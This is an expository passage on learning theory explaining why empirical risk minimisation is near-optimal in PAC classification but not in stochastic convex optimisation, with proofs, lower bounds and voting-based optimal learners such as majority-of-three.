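# Why empirical risk minimisation is near-optimal for PAC learning but not for stochastic convex optimisation

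## The three sample sizes being compared

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the most common way to choose a model from data in machine learning. It selects, from the models under consideration, one with the lowest average loss on the sample. Least squares and maximum likelihood are both instances, as Vapnik pointed out in 1991 in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*. Statistical learning theory studies when a model that fits the sample also does well on new data from the same source, and how large the sample has to be for this to happen.

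The first sample size is the number of examples ERM needs, and the second is the number the best possible method needs. Both are necessary to judge ERM. If ERM needs 10,000 examples on some problem, ERM may be wasteful, or the problem may be so hard that every method needs as many. The third is the number of examples required by the standard proof that ERM works. This proof relies on a property called uniform convergence, and may require more examples than ERM itself does. How the three sample sizes compare depends on the kind of learning problem.

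### A common framework

Vapnik's general learning problem covers both PAC learning and stochastic convex optimisation. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) defines it by a set H of candidates, a set Z of possible examples, and a loss f(h, z), the penalty that candidate h incurs on example z. The learner knows H, Z and f, but not the probability distribution D from which the examples come. It sees only a sample S of n independent draws z₁, …, zₙ from D.

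Each candidate then has two averages. Its population risk is the expected loss on a fresh example, and its empirical risk is the average loss on the sample:

F(h) = E f(h, z), with z drawn from D

F_S(h) = (f(h, z₁) + … + f(h, zₙ)) / n

The goal is a small F, but the learner can compute only F_S. Its excess risk is the population risk of its output minus the lowest population risk in H. This measures only the risk added by not knowing D, so a learner can have zero excess risk and still predict badly if every candidate in H is poor.

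A learning rule is any function from samples to outputs. An ERM rule is one that always outputs a minimiser of F_S, and there may be many such rules, because F_S may have many minimisers. Suppose the candidates are intervals on a line, which label the points inside them 1 and the points outside them 0. The sample has points at 1 and 7 labelled 0, and points at 3 and 4 labelled 1. The closed interval [3, 4] and the open interval (1, 7) both make no errors on this sample, and the same is true of every interval between them. A rule that returns the tightest fit and a rule that returns the loosest are therefore both ERM rules. If the true interval is [3, 4], the second rule errs on every new point between 1 and 3 or between 4 and 7.

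The sample size that ERM needs depends on which minimiser it returns. The worst-case ERM returns the empirical risk minimiser with the highest population risk, and the best-case ERM returns the one with the lowest. A guarantee for the worst case therefore holds for any algorithm that minimises the empirical risk. A looser notion is the ε-ERM, a rule whose output has empirical risk within ε of the minimum. Some good learners are ε-ERMs but not ERMs.

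### Binary classification and the VC dimension

In binary classification, an example is a pair z = (x, y) of an object x and a label y, which is 0 or 1. The candidates are classifiers, functions h that assign a label to each object, and their set H is called the class. The 0–1 loss is 1 if h(x) differs from y and 0 otherwise. With this loss, population risk is the probability of an error on a new example, and empirical risk is the fraction of errors on the sample.

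The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how rich a class of classifiers is. Counting the classifiers would not work, because most classes of interest are infinite. A class shatters a finite set of points if, for every way of labelling those points with 0s and 1s, some classifier in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension, written d_VC, is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

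Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2. Given two points, an interval can cover both, neither, only the left one or only the right one, so all four labellings are possible. With three points, no interval covers the outer two and misses the middle one, so the labelling 1, 0, 1 is impossible. Linear classifiers on k-dimensional vectors have VC dimension k + 1. Shattering matters for learning because the labels of some points in a shattered set give no information about the labels of the others. However the others are labelled, some classifier in the class fits both those labels and the known ones.

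In these two examples the VC dimension equals the number of parameters, but this isn't true in general. The classifiers that output 1 where sin(θx) is positive and 0 elsewhere have a single parameter, θ, but their VC dimension is infinite.

Theorists study classification under two assumptions about D. In the realisable case, some classifier in the class H makes no errors, so the lowest population risk is zero. In the agnostic case, D is arbitrary, so labels may be noisy or H may not contain a good classifier. Learning is never harder in the realisable case, because it allows fewer distributions. A proper learner must output a member of H, while an improper learner may output any function from objects to labels, though its excess risk is still measured against the best member of H.

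### Stochastic convex optimisation

In the second setting, the candidate set H is the unit ball of R^d, which contains every vector w of d real numbers with length at most 1. Here d is the number of parameters and is unrelated to d_VC. For every example z, the loss f(w, z) must be convex and 1-Lipschitz in w. Convex means that between any two points, the graph of the loss lies on or below the straight line joining its values there. 1-Lipschitz means that moving w by some distance changes the loss by at most that distance.

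A simple instance is f(w, z) = ‖w − z‖, the distance from w to a data point z in the ball. Minimising the population risk then means finding the point with the smallest expected distance to a data point. Empirical minimisers can tie here too. With d = 1 and sample points at −0.5 and 0.5, every w between them minimises the total distance to the sample.

We can fix the radius and the Lipschitz constant at 1 without losing generality. Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, notes that a problem with radius R and Lipschitz constant L reduces to this one by rescaling, with accuracy ε/(LR) in place of ε. Feldman also describes each example as a convex function on the ball, which the learner sees in full, whereas an example in classification reveals only one label at one point. These functions can be very complicated, and they need not share any structure beyond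 convexity and the Lipschitz bound.

### The chain of inequalities

Fix an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. The three sample sizes are as follows.

- **Best learner**, n_best(ε, δ): the smallest n for which *some* learning rule has, for every allowed distribution D, excess risk at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.
- **Worst-case ERM**, n_ERM(ε, δ): the smallest n for which *every* ERM rule has that guarantee.
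- **Uniform convergence**, n_UC(ε, δ): the smallest n for which, for every allowed D, with probability at least 1 − δ, the empirical and population risks of all candidates in H are simultaneously within ε of each other.

If no n suffices, the number is infinite. Daniely, Sabato and colleagues (2013), in *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle*, define the first two in this way for classification, as an infimum over all algorithms and a supremum over all ERM rules. Cheng, Molinaro and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Stochastic Optimization with Integer Variables*, define all three for optimisation problems, with the best learner restricted to proper ones. Admitting improper learners can only lower n_best, so the following chain holds either way:

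n_best(ε, δ) ≤ n_ERM(ε, δ) ≤ n_UC(ε/2, δ)

The first inequality is immediate, since an ERM rule is itself a learning rule. For the second, suppose that the empirical and population risks of every candidate are within ε/2 of each other. Let ĥ be any empirical minimiser and h⋆ a candidate with the lowest population risk. Then

F(ĥ) ≤ F_S(ĥ) + ε/2 ≤ F_S(h⋆) + ε/2 ≤ F(h⋆) + ε.

The first step holds because the two risks are close at ĥ, and the last because they are close at h⋆. The middle step holds because ĥ minimises F_S. The argument doesn't depend on how the rule breaks ties, so the bound covers the worst-case ERM.

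Empirical risk is easier to keep close to true risk for h⋆ than for ĥ. Because h⋆ depends on D but not on the sample, F_S(h⋆) is an ordinary average of independent terms and gets close to F(h⋆) quickly as the sample grows. But ĥ depends on the sample and was chosen for its low empirical risk, which may well be far below its true risk. Uniform convergence handles this by controlling the gap for all candidates at once, including those that no ERM rule would output.

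For a finite H, uniform convergence requires only a modest sample. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that one fixed candidate's two risks differ by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Adding these chances over all candidates gives uniform convergence at accuracy ε once n is at least ln(2|H|/δ)/(2ε²). With 1,000 candidates, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, a sample of 2,120 is enough for every ERM rule to reach excess risk 0.1. For an infinite H the sum is infinite, so the bound needs some other measure of size in place of |H|.

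Uniform convergence can also fail for trivial reasons. Cheng and colleagues give an example in which the loss, with some probability, equals a large constant M for every candidate, and otherwise equals zero. All candidates are equally good, so no learner needs any data, but the sample average can differ from the expected loss by an arbitrarily large amount as M grows, and n_UC is infinite. They fix this by subtracting from each loss its value at the origin, which changes neither the minimisers nor the excess risk. A 1-Lipschitz loss on the unit ball then stays between −1 and 1. *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff, 2023) achieves the same effect by assuming that losses lie in that range.

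Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss another degenerate case, which goes back to Vapnik. If we add to any learning problem a candidate whose loss is strictly lower than every other candidate's on every example, every ERM rule picks it after a single example, even though the other candidates' risks need not converge uniformly. Vapnik had stated that uniform convergence is necessary and sufficient for ERM to succeed in the limit, and he later introduced a stricter notion of success to exclude such cases. This construction is impossible in binary classification, because every classifier is right on either (x, 0) or (x, 1), so no added classifier can have strictly lower loss on both.

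Outside the degenerate cases, the question for a given family of problems is which of the two inequalities is strict, and by how much. For stochastic convex optimisation in a fixed finite dimension d, all three sample sizes are finite, so the question is how fast each grows with d.

### What "optimal" means

The definition of n_best requires a single rule whose guarantee holds for every distribution, even if an adversary who knows the rule picks the distribution. If the rule could be chosen after the distribution D, no samples would be needed, because some rule always outputs the best candidate for D.

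The same idea with n fixed gives the minimax risk, which is the smallest worst-case excess risk that any rule can achieve, where the worst case is taken over distributions. A rule is minimax optimal if its worst-case excess risk matches the minimax risk up to a constant factor. Risk bounds can be converted to sample sizes. For example, if the excess risk is of order 1/√n, reducing it to ε requires n of order 1/ε². Many of the results fix δ at a constant such as 1/2, which hides a dependence on ln(1/δ) but still shows the dependence on ε and the dimension.

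The order of quantifiers also determines what a lower-bound proof must show. A lower bound on n_best requires a bad distribution for every rule, and the usual method is to draw the distribution at random from a family and show that no rule does well on average. A lower bound on n_ERM is much easier to prove, since one distribution and one bad way of breaking ties are enough. The tie-breaking can be tailored to the distribution, because the adversary chooses both.

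Minimax optimality concerns the worst case, so an optimal rule may still do worse than some other rule on the distribution a practitioner faces. It also concerns the amount of data a rule needs, not its computing time, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explicitly set aside. Finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors on noisily labelled data is computationally hard in general, but the comparison still includes rules that do so. Computers handle convex problems well, but ERM needs more data than necessary on them.

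According to *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026), even the worst-case ERM is minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors in binary classification, but not in stochastic convex optimisation. There, the best learner needs about 1/ε² examples whatever the dimension d, while the worst-case ERM needs about d/ε + 1/ε² and uniform convergence needs about d/ε². With a million parameters and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the best learner needs 100 examples, the worst-case ERM about ten million, and uniform convergence a hundred million.

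PAC learning, a common name for the first setting, stands for "probably approximately correct" learning, where δ quantifies "probably" and ε quantifies "approximately". Some authors use the name for a much wider range of problems, but here "PAC learning" without a qualifier means binary classification. The restriction to two labels matters because Daniely and colleagues found classes with infinitely many labels that some ERM rules learn and others never do.

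## Binary classification with error-free labels

In the realisable case, some classifier h⋆ in the class H makes no errors, so the excess risk of a classifier equals its error, the probability that it mislabels a new object. Since h⋆ fits every sample perfectly, the empirical minimisers are the classifiers in H that are consistent with the sample, meaning they make no mistakes on it. ERM may output any of them.

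With error-free labels, the worst-case ERM can need log(1/ε) times as many examples as the best learner, even though this case is easier than learning from noisy labels. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) recounts that the worst-case ERM matches the best learner up to a constant factor when labels are noisy.

### Why consistency is enough

We call a classifier bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad classifier mislabels each example with probability more than ε, so it labels all n examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). If H is finite, we can add up these probabilities, so the probability that at least one bad classifier labels all n examples correctly is at most |H|·e^(−εn). This is at most δ once n is at least ln(|H|/δ)/ε. With 1,000 classifiers, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, a sample of 100 is enough. The uniform convergence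 argument required 2,120 examples for the same guarantee.

ERM needs fewer examples than uniform convergence because its requirement is weaker. Uniform convergence requires an accurate estimate of every candidate's error rate, even for candidates that are wrong half the time. On n examples, the observed error rate of such a candidate typically differs from the true one by about 1/(2√n), so an accuracy of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² examples. But ERM fails only if a bad classifier makes no mistakes on the sample. A classifier that is wrong half the time makes no mistakes on n examples with probability 2^(−n), and one with error ε makes its first mistake after about 1/ε examples on average. So n_ERM grows like 1/ε and n_UC like 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.01 they differ by a factor of roughly 100.

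For an infinite class, the sum over classifiers gives no useful bound, but many classifiers label the relevant points identically. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension d_VC can produce at most (eN/d_VC)^d_VC distinct labellings of N points, provided N is at least d_VC. This bound is polynomial in N, whereas there are 2^N possible labellings. For example, intervals on a line produce only 5,051 of the roughly 10^30 possible labellings of 100 points.

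Whether a classifier is bad depends on points outside the sample, so counting labellings of the sample alone is not enough. The standard proof solves this problem by introducing an imaginary second sample.

1. Draw n further examples T, which the learner never sees. Suppose some bad classifier is consistent with S, and fix one. Its choice does not depend on T, so it makes more than εn errors on T on average, and for n ≥ 8/ε it makes at least εn/2 with probability at least 1/2. The probability that a bad classifier survives S is therefore at most twice the probability that some classifier makes no errors on S and at least εn/2 on T.
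2. Pool the 2n examples and split them at random into S and T, which leaves their joint distribution unchanged. A classifier that errs on k of the pooled examples looks perfect on S only if all k land in T. This happens with probability at most 2^(−k).
3. Once the pool is fixed, only the labels on its 2n points matter, and H produces at most (2en/d_VC)^d_VC labellings of them. Adding up over labellings gives

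P(some bad classifier is consistent with S) ≤ 2 · (2en/d_VC)^d_VC · 2^(−εn/2).

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every consistent classifier has error at most

(2/n) · (d_VC log₂(2en/d_VC) + log₂(2/δ)).

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues obtained a bound of this form in 1989, following Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It implies that every ERM rule succeeds with n of order (d_VC log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε. For d_VC = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound gives about 2,150 examples.

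### What every learner needs

Part of this sample requirement applies to every learner. Suppose two classifiers in H agree on an object a and disagree on an object b, and each example is b with probability just over ε and a otherwise. With probability about (1 − ε)^n, the sample contains only copies of a, which fit both classifiers equally well. Whatever label the learner then gives b is wrong under one of the two classifiers, and if that classifier is the correct one, the learner's error exceeds ε. Blumer and colleagues give the resulting lower bound as ((1 − ε)/ε)·ln(1/δ) examples.

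The dependence on the VC dimension comes from rare points whose labels the learner can only guess. The construction uses a set of d_VC points that H shatters. One point has probability 1 − 8ε, and the other d_VC − 1 share the remaining 8ε equally. Independent coin flips determine the labels of these rare points. The problem is realisable because H shatters the set, so some classifier in H fits every possible labelling.

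Suppose that n = (d_VC − 1)/(32ε). On average, (d_VC − 1)/4 of the examples fall on rare points, so with probability at least 1/2 the learner sees no more than half of the rare points. It can do no better than guess the labels of the unseen ones, and with probability at least 1/2 it gets at least half of them wrong. Its error is then at least a quarter of 8ε, or 2ε. This happens with probability at least 1/4 over the coin flips and the sample, so for some fixed labelling the learner fails with probability at least 1/4 over the sample. With d_VC = 101 and ε = 0.01, for example, 100 rare points share 8% of the probability, and a sample of 312 contains about 25 draws from them.

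In *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved that every learner, even one that knows H and how often each object comes up, needs on the order of (d_VC + log(1/δ))/ε examples. This lower bound is smaller than the ERM guarantee by a factor of log(1/ε) on the d_VC term, and for decades no one knew whether a better learner or a better lower bound would close the gap.

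### An ERM that always picks an unseen point

The logarithmic factor is unavoidable for some ERM rules. Suppose there are N equally likely points, and let H contain the N classifiers that each label exactly one point 1, plus the empty classifier, which labels every point 0. The VC dimension is 1, since no classifier in H labels two points 1. Let the target be the empty classifier, so every label in the sample is 0.

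One ERM outputs the empty classifier until the sample contains a 1, and here its error is zero from the start. Another ERM assigns 1 to a single unseen point as long as one remains. Its classifier is also consistent with the sample, but has error 1/N until the sample contains every point. Waiting for every point to appear is the coupon-collector problem. When k points are missing, the next new one takes N/k draws on average, so the expected total is N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N), or roughly N ln N. For N = 100 it is about 519 draws, of which the last point takes 100.

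So if ε is just below 1/N, this ERM needs about (1/ε)·ln(1/ε) examples. The cautious rule needs at most about ln(1/δ)/ε for any target in H, because it fails only if the target assigns label 1 to a point with probability above ε and that point is missing from the sample. With N = 100 and δ = 1/2, the cautious rule needs 69 examples and this ERM needs about 497.

*Majority-of-Three* (Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2024) describes the version for larger VC dimensions. The class contains every labelling with at most d_VC ones, and the bad ERM assigns the label 1 to as many unseen points as it can. On a domain of about n/log(n/d_VC) points, its error is of order d_VC log(n/d_VC)/n, which matches the upper bound. The domain in these examples grows with n, but the logarithm can remain even when the distribution is fixed as n grows. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) shows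 this by combining infinitely many coupon-collector problems in one distribution, where the points in group t share a probability of 2^(−t). The worst-case ERM then has error of order log(n)/n for infinitely many n.

Hanneke (2015) shows in *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* that the star number determines which classes allow such bad ERMs. The star number is the largest number of points for which H contains a central classifier and, for each point, another classifier that differs from the central one at that point and none of the others. If the star number is finite, every consistent rule has error of order 1/n for a fixed class. If it is infinite, the best guarantee that holds for all consistent rules is of order log(n)/n. Thresholds on a line have star number 2. Linear classifiers in the plane have an infinite star number, because a line can separate any one of finitely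 many points on a circle from the rest.

Even where the star number is infinite, a well-chosen ERM may avoid the logarithm. The support vector machine (SVM) outputs the consistent linear classifier that leaves the widest gap between the two labels. In k dimensions its output depends on at most k + 1 of the examples, and removing any other example doesn't change it. Suppose we draw n + 1 examples and train the SVM on all but one, chosen at random. Unless the omitted example is among those k + 1, the SVM outputs the same classifier as it would with all n + 1 examples, and so labels the omitted one correctly. The expected error on a new example is therefore at most (k + 1)/(n + 1), with no logarithm. Vapnik and Chervonenkis knew this argument, but a matching bound with high probability remained open until *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues,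 2020) proved it. The best-case ERM is thus optimal up to a constant factor on linear classifiers, while the worst-case ERM is not.

But for some classes, no proper learner is optimal, and so no ERM is either. Suppose we remove the empty classifier from the class above, so that every classifier in H labels exactly one point 1. Let the target's point have probability zero and let the other N − 1 points be equally likely. The sample again contains only 0s. A proper learner has to label some point 1, and unless it picks the target's point, its error is 1/(N − 1). It can't identify that point until it has seen all the others, so the number of examples it needs is again that of the coupon collector problem. An improper learner can output the empty classifier and make no errors. Bousquet and colleagues used this idea to construct classes of every VC dimension on which all proper learners need on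 the order of (d_VC log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples.

### Removing the logarithm by voting

A learner that avoids the logarithm on every class must therefore be improper. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth had found one in 1994, the one-inclusion graph algorithm, though its guarantee holds only on average over samples. To label a new point, the algorithm builds a graph whose vertices are all the labellings that H produces on the n sample points and the new one. An edge joins any two labellings that differ at a single point, and the edges can be directed so that at most d_VC of them leave any vertex. If the sample doesn't determine the new label, exactly two labellings fit, and the algorithm chooses the one that the edge between them points to. It errs only if that edge leads away from the true labelling. At most d_VC edges do, so the algorithm errs for at most d_VC of the n + 1 points that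 might have been the new one, and its expected error is at most d_VC/(n + 1).

This is close to the best possible. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) quote a lower bound of about (d_VC − 1)/(2en) on the expected error of any rule. But an algorithm with low expected error can still make large errors occasionally. Warmuth conjectured in 2004 that the algorithm is also optimal with high probability, but a 2023 paper refuted this, as Aden-Ali and colleagues recount. For some classes and some ways of directing the edges, the algorithm's error is of order d_VC/(δn) with probability at least δ.

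The high-probability guarantees came from majority votes over ERMs. A majority vote over members of H need not be in H. For example, the majority vote of the intervals [0, 2], [1, 5] and [4, 6] is the union of [1, 2] and [4, 5], which is not an interval.

Hans Simon supplied the main idea in 2015. Suppose that a classifier g has error p, and train h by ERM on n fresh examples. About pn of these fall in the region where g errs, and h is right on all of them. By the ERM bound applied inside that region, h errs on at most a fraction of order d_VC log(pn/d_VC)/(pn) of it. The probability that both err is p times this fraction, or

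d_VC log(pn/d_VC)/n,

leaving aside the terms in δ. The error p has cancelled everywhere except inside the logarithm. If g also comes from ERM, then pn/d_VC is at most of order log(n/d_VC), so the logarithm has become a logarithm of a logarithm. A vote of three errs only where two of the three err, and it inherits this bound. With more voters Simon could iterate the logarithm further, but the constant factor grew with every round.

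Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed the logarithm completely. His learner splits the sample into four quarters S₀, S₁, S₂ and S₃ and calls itself three times on S₀. Each call also receives a different two of the other three quarters and includes them whole in every training set it creates. The recursion stops when fewer than four examples are left to split. The learner then runs ERM on each training set and takes the majority vote.

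The voters from the call that leaves out S₁ are trained without it, while all voters from the other two calls are consistent with it. Simon's argument therefore applies to a pair made up of g, which is now the first call's majority vote instead of a single ERM, and a voter from either of the other calls. By induction, the error p of g is already of order d_VC/n, so the quantity pn/d_VC inside the logarithm is a constant. Wherever the full vote errs, the majority within at least one call errs too, and so do at least a quarter of the voters from the other two calls. The error of the full vote is therefore at most 12 times the chance that such a pair errs together. Hanneke bounds that chance by 150(d_VC + ln(18/δ))/(n + 1), so the constant in his final bound is 1,800. The sample size is of order (d_VC + log(1/δ))/ε, the same as the lower bound.

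For a sample of about a million (4¹⁰), this takes 59,049 runs of ERM, each on about two thirds of the data. *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (Larsen, 2022) proved that bagging, an older method that needs much less computation, also works. Bagging, which Breiman introduced in 1996, runs ERM on random samples drawn with replacement from the data and takes a majority vote. It needs only 18 ln(2n/δ) such samples, which is 316 for the same n and δ = 0.05, and each may be as small as 2% of the data. The proof is harder than Hanneke's because a few dozen random samples together cover almost all of the data, leaving no held-out part on which to test a group of voters. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (Høgsgaard, 2025) further reduced the computation in each run with an optimal learner that never gives ERM more than 550·d_VC examples at a time, however large n is.

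### Three voters are enough

The simplest learner of this kind splits the sample into three equal blocks, runs the same ERM on each, and takes the majority vote. Aden-Ali and colleagues proved in 2024 that its expected error is of order d_VC/n for any ERM. Their high-probability bound had an extra log log factor, which they conjectured was unnecessary. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy proved the conjecture in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (June 2026).

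The bound on the expected error follows from a lemma in their proof. Let k = n/3 be the block size, and let p(x) be the probability, over the draw of a block, that the ERM trained on it mislabels x. A single ERM has expected error E p(X), where X is a new object. The vote mislabels x only if at least two of the three classifiers do. The blocks are independent, so any given pair of classifiers both mislabel x with probability p(x)². There are three pairs, so the vote has expected error at most 3·E p(X)².

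The lemma limits how common the objects with large p(x) can be. For every a between 0 and 1,

P(p(X) > a) ≤ (160/(ak)) · (d_VC ln(e/a) + 1).

To see why, let G be the set of objects with p(x) > a, and let β be its probability. On average, the ERM errs on more than a fraction a of G, so with probability at least a/2 it errs on more than a fraction a/2 of G. About βk of the block's examples fall in G, and the ERM classifies all of them correctly. By the double-sample bound applied inside G, the probability that some consistent classifier errs on more than a fraction a/2 of G shrinks exponentially in aβk. Since this probability is at least a/2, aβk is at most of order d_VC ln(e/a) + 1.

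Now the expected square is an integral over a, and the extra factor of a cancels the 1/a in the lemma:

3·E p(X)² = 3·∫₀¹ 2a·P(p(X) > a) da ≤ (960/k)·∫₀¹ (d_VC ln(e/a) + 1) da = 960(2d_VC + 1)/k.

With k = n/3, this is 2,880(2d_VC + 1)/n. For a single ERM we would integrate P(p(X) > a) itself, and the remaining 1/a would bring back logarithms of n.

The coupon-collector example shows the effect of the squaring when N = 100, there are 300 examples, and the bad ERM chooses at random among the unseen points. Trained on all 300 examples, it has an unseen point to choose about 99% of the time, and its error is then 0.01. Trained on a block of 100, it also errs on one point, but any two of the three blocks lead to the same point with probability only 1/100. The vote is therefore correct on every point at least 97% of the time, and its expected error is about 0.0003. If the ERM instead takes the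 first unseen point in some fixed order, its three choices coincide more often, and the vote errs on at least one point in about half of all samples.

Using non-overlapping blocks is important. In Simon's version with three voters, the first ERM gets one block, the second gets two and the third gets all three. Aden-Ali and colleagues construct a class and an ERM for which this version, despite using more data per voter, has error of order (d_VC/n)·log log(n/d_VC) with probability at least 2/3. Their ERM uses the shared data to repeat an error.

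To get from the expected error to a high-probability bound, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy apply the squaring to q new objects at once. The q-th moment of the probability that two ERMs err together equals the expected square of the probability that one ERM errs on all q objects. They bound this expected square by adding the objects one at a time, and choose q close to ln(1/δ). With probability 1 − δ, the error is then at most 10⁷(d_VC + log(1/δ))/n. Rawal first found a longer proof, and the shorter recursive argument was developed from runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on hints distilled from that proof.

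The theorems settle how the sample size grows, but their constants are too large to justify preferring voting at realistic sample sizes. For d_VC = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the classical bound guarantees success for every ERM with about 2,150 examples, while Hanneke's bound requires about 286,000 and the bound for majority of three requires more than a billion. Hanneke's guarantee overtakes the classical one only when n exceeds d_VC by a factor of around 10²⁷⁰. The large constants probably come more from the proofs than from the learners, since in the example with 100 points the vote was already far ahead at 300 examples. Hanneke calls his constants quite large and suggests looking for better ones next.

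## Binary classification with noisy labels

In the agnostic case, even the best classifier in H may make mistakes, so one mistake on the sample doesn't rule a classifier out, and ERM has to compare error rates. Telling apart two classifiers with errors of 30% and 31% takes thousands of examples, because the observed error rate of each fluctuates by about 0.46/√n on n examples. With error-free labels, a classifier with 1% error is typically ruled out after about 100 examples, because it has made a mistake on one of them.

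Learning is harder here, but it is harder for every method, and ERM loses its disadvantage. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, state the classical result: the best learner needs on the order of

(d_VC + log(1/δ))/ε²

examples, and any ERM rule succeeds with that many, without the extra log(1/ε) of the error-free case. Uniform convergence needs a sample of the same order, so all three sample sizes agree up to constants.

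### Uniform convergence over a VC class

The upper bound is a theorem about all classifiers in H at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

|F(h) − F_S(h)| ≤ C·√((d_VC + ln(1/δ))/n),

where C is a constant that depends on neither H nor D. The proof has three steps, called symmetrisation, counting and chaining.

Symmetrisation removes the unknown population risk. As in the error-free proof, we compare F_S(h) with the error rate on an imaginary second sample T. For each i, we flip a fair coin to decide whether to exchange the i-th examples of S and T, which leaves their joint distribution unchanged. These flips attach a random sign σᵢ, either +1 or −1, to each example, and the result is

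E max_h (F(h) − F_S(h)) ≤ 2·E max_h (σ₁f(h, z₁) + … + σₙf(h, zₙ))/n.

The right-hand side measures how closely the mistakes of a classifier in H can match random signs. For a fixed classifier, the signed average is zero in expectation. If H can produce every pattern of mistakes on the sample, some classifier errs exactly where the sign is +1, so the expected maximum is 1/2.

Most classes lie between these extremes, and counting labellings shows where. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, H produces at most N = (en/d_VC)^d_VC labellings of the sample. After we subtract a term common to all classifiers, the signed average for one labelling has standard deviation 1/(2√n) and tails like those of a normal distribution. The expected maximum of N such averages is at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations, which gives

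E max_h (F(h) − F_S(h)) ≤ √(2·d_VC·ln(en/d_VC)/n).

For d_VC = 10 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.13. It already has the right form except for the logarithm.

The logarithm remains because the count treats all N labellings as unrelated, when many of them differ at only a few points and so have nearly the same signed average. Chaining takes advantage of this by approximating each labelling in stages. At stage j we keep a list of labellings such that every labelling H produces differs from one on the list at no more than a fraction 4^(−j) of the sample points. Haussler showed in 1995 that about (c·4^j)^d_VC labellings are enough for the list, where c is a constant, however large the sample is. Moving from one stage to the next changes only a fraction of about 4^(−j) of the labels, so it changes the signed average by only about 2^(−j)/√n. The largest change at stage j is then of order 2^(−j)·√(d_VC(j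 + 1)/n), and adding up the stages gives

Σⱼ 2^(−j)·√(d_VC(j + 1)/n) < 3·√(d_VC/n).

The later stages involve many more labellings, but each change affects so few points that these stages add little in total. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* credits this improvement to Talagrand (1994). *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning* (Zhang, 2026) also uses Haussler's estimate to obtain a bound without the logarithm.

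These bounds are on the average of the largest gap over samples. Replacing one example changes every empirical risk by at most 1/n, so by a standard concentration inequality the largest gap exceeds its average by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ. The ln(1/δ) in the theorem comes from this step.

Chaining improves the order of the bound but does not make it smaller at realistic sample sizes. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) keeps track of the constant in the chaining argument and bounds the average gap by 60·√(d_VC/n). This is smaller than the bound with the logarithm only if n is more than about 10⁷⁸¹ times d_VC.

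### The biased-coin lower bound

To show that no learner does better, we take d_VC equally likely points that H shatters. At each point, the label is 1 with probability either 1/2 + b or 1/2 − b, chosen by an independent fair coin flip that the learner does not see. The best classifier predicts the more likely label at every point, and H contains this classifier because H shatters the points. Predicting the less likely label at one point adds 2b/d_VC to the risk, so a classifier's excess risk is 2b times the fraction of points where it does this.

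The learner sees about k = n/d_VC labels at each point. The likelier label leads by 2bk on average, with a standard deviation of about √k, so the lead is unreliable until k is at least of order 1/b². If b = 0.04 and k = 100, the lead averages 8 with a standard deviation of 10, and the less likely label is ahead about 21% of the time. Labels at other points don't help, because the coins are independent. Every learner therefore has an expected excess risk of about 0.08 × 0.21, or 0.017.

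If b is a suitable constant multiple of ε, a learner with excess risk ε must get most of the points right. That takes order 1/ε² labels at each of d_VC points, or d_VC/ε² examples in total. Zhang describes a simpler problem that gives the term in δ. All the probability is on one point, whose coin favours either 0 or 1, and the learner must identify the favoured label with failure probability at most δ. This takes order log(1/δ)/ε² flips.

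ERM handles these coins as well as any method can. On a shattered set, it outputs the majority label at each point, and the majority label is also the best guess. ERM rules differ only where the vote is tied, which includes the points that the sample misses. Kontorovich and Pinelis (2016), in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, worked out the exact minimax risk when H consists of all labellings of d_VC points. One ERM rule attains it exactly: it breaks ties in favour of the first label it saw at the point, and flips a fair coin at points it never saw. As n/d_VC grows, the minimax expected excess risk approaches

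0.16997·√(d_VC/n),

and every other ERM rule comes within order d_VC/n of it.

Every class of VC dimension d_VC contains such a shattered set, so none is easier than this one, but some may be harder. Kontorovich and Pinelis believe that current methods cannot determine the exact constant for the hardest class. With 100 examples per unit of VC dimension, their lower bound on the expected excess risk is about 0.017, while the counting argument gives an upper bound of 0.33 for ERM. The two bounds differ by a factor of about 20.

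They also correct a calculation mistake in a textbook proof that every learner needs at least 8·d_VC/ε² examples. The corrected proof gives a lower bound of d_VC/(512ε²).

### Why slow uniform convergence means slow learning

The same shattered points explain both bounds. Suppose first that all the coins are fair. Every classifier then has population risk 1/2, but ERM chooses the majority label at each point, so with 100 labels per point its empirical risk is about 0.46. The gap of 0.04 comes entirely from fitting noise. In general the gap is about 0.4·√(d_VC/n), so uniform convergence at accuracy ε needs on the order of d_VC/ε² examples.

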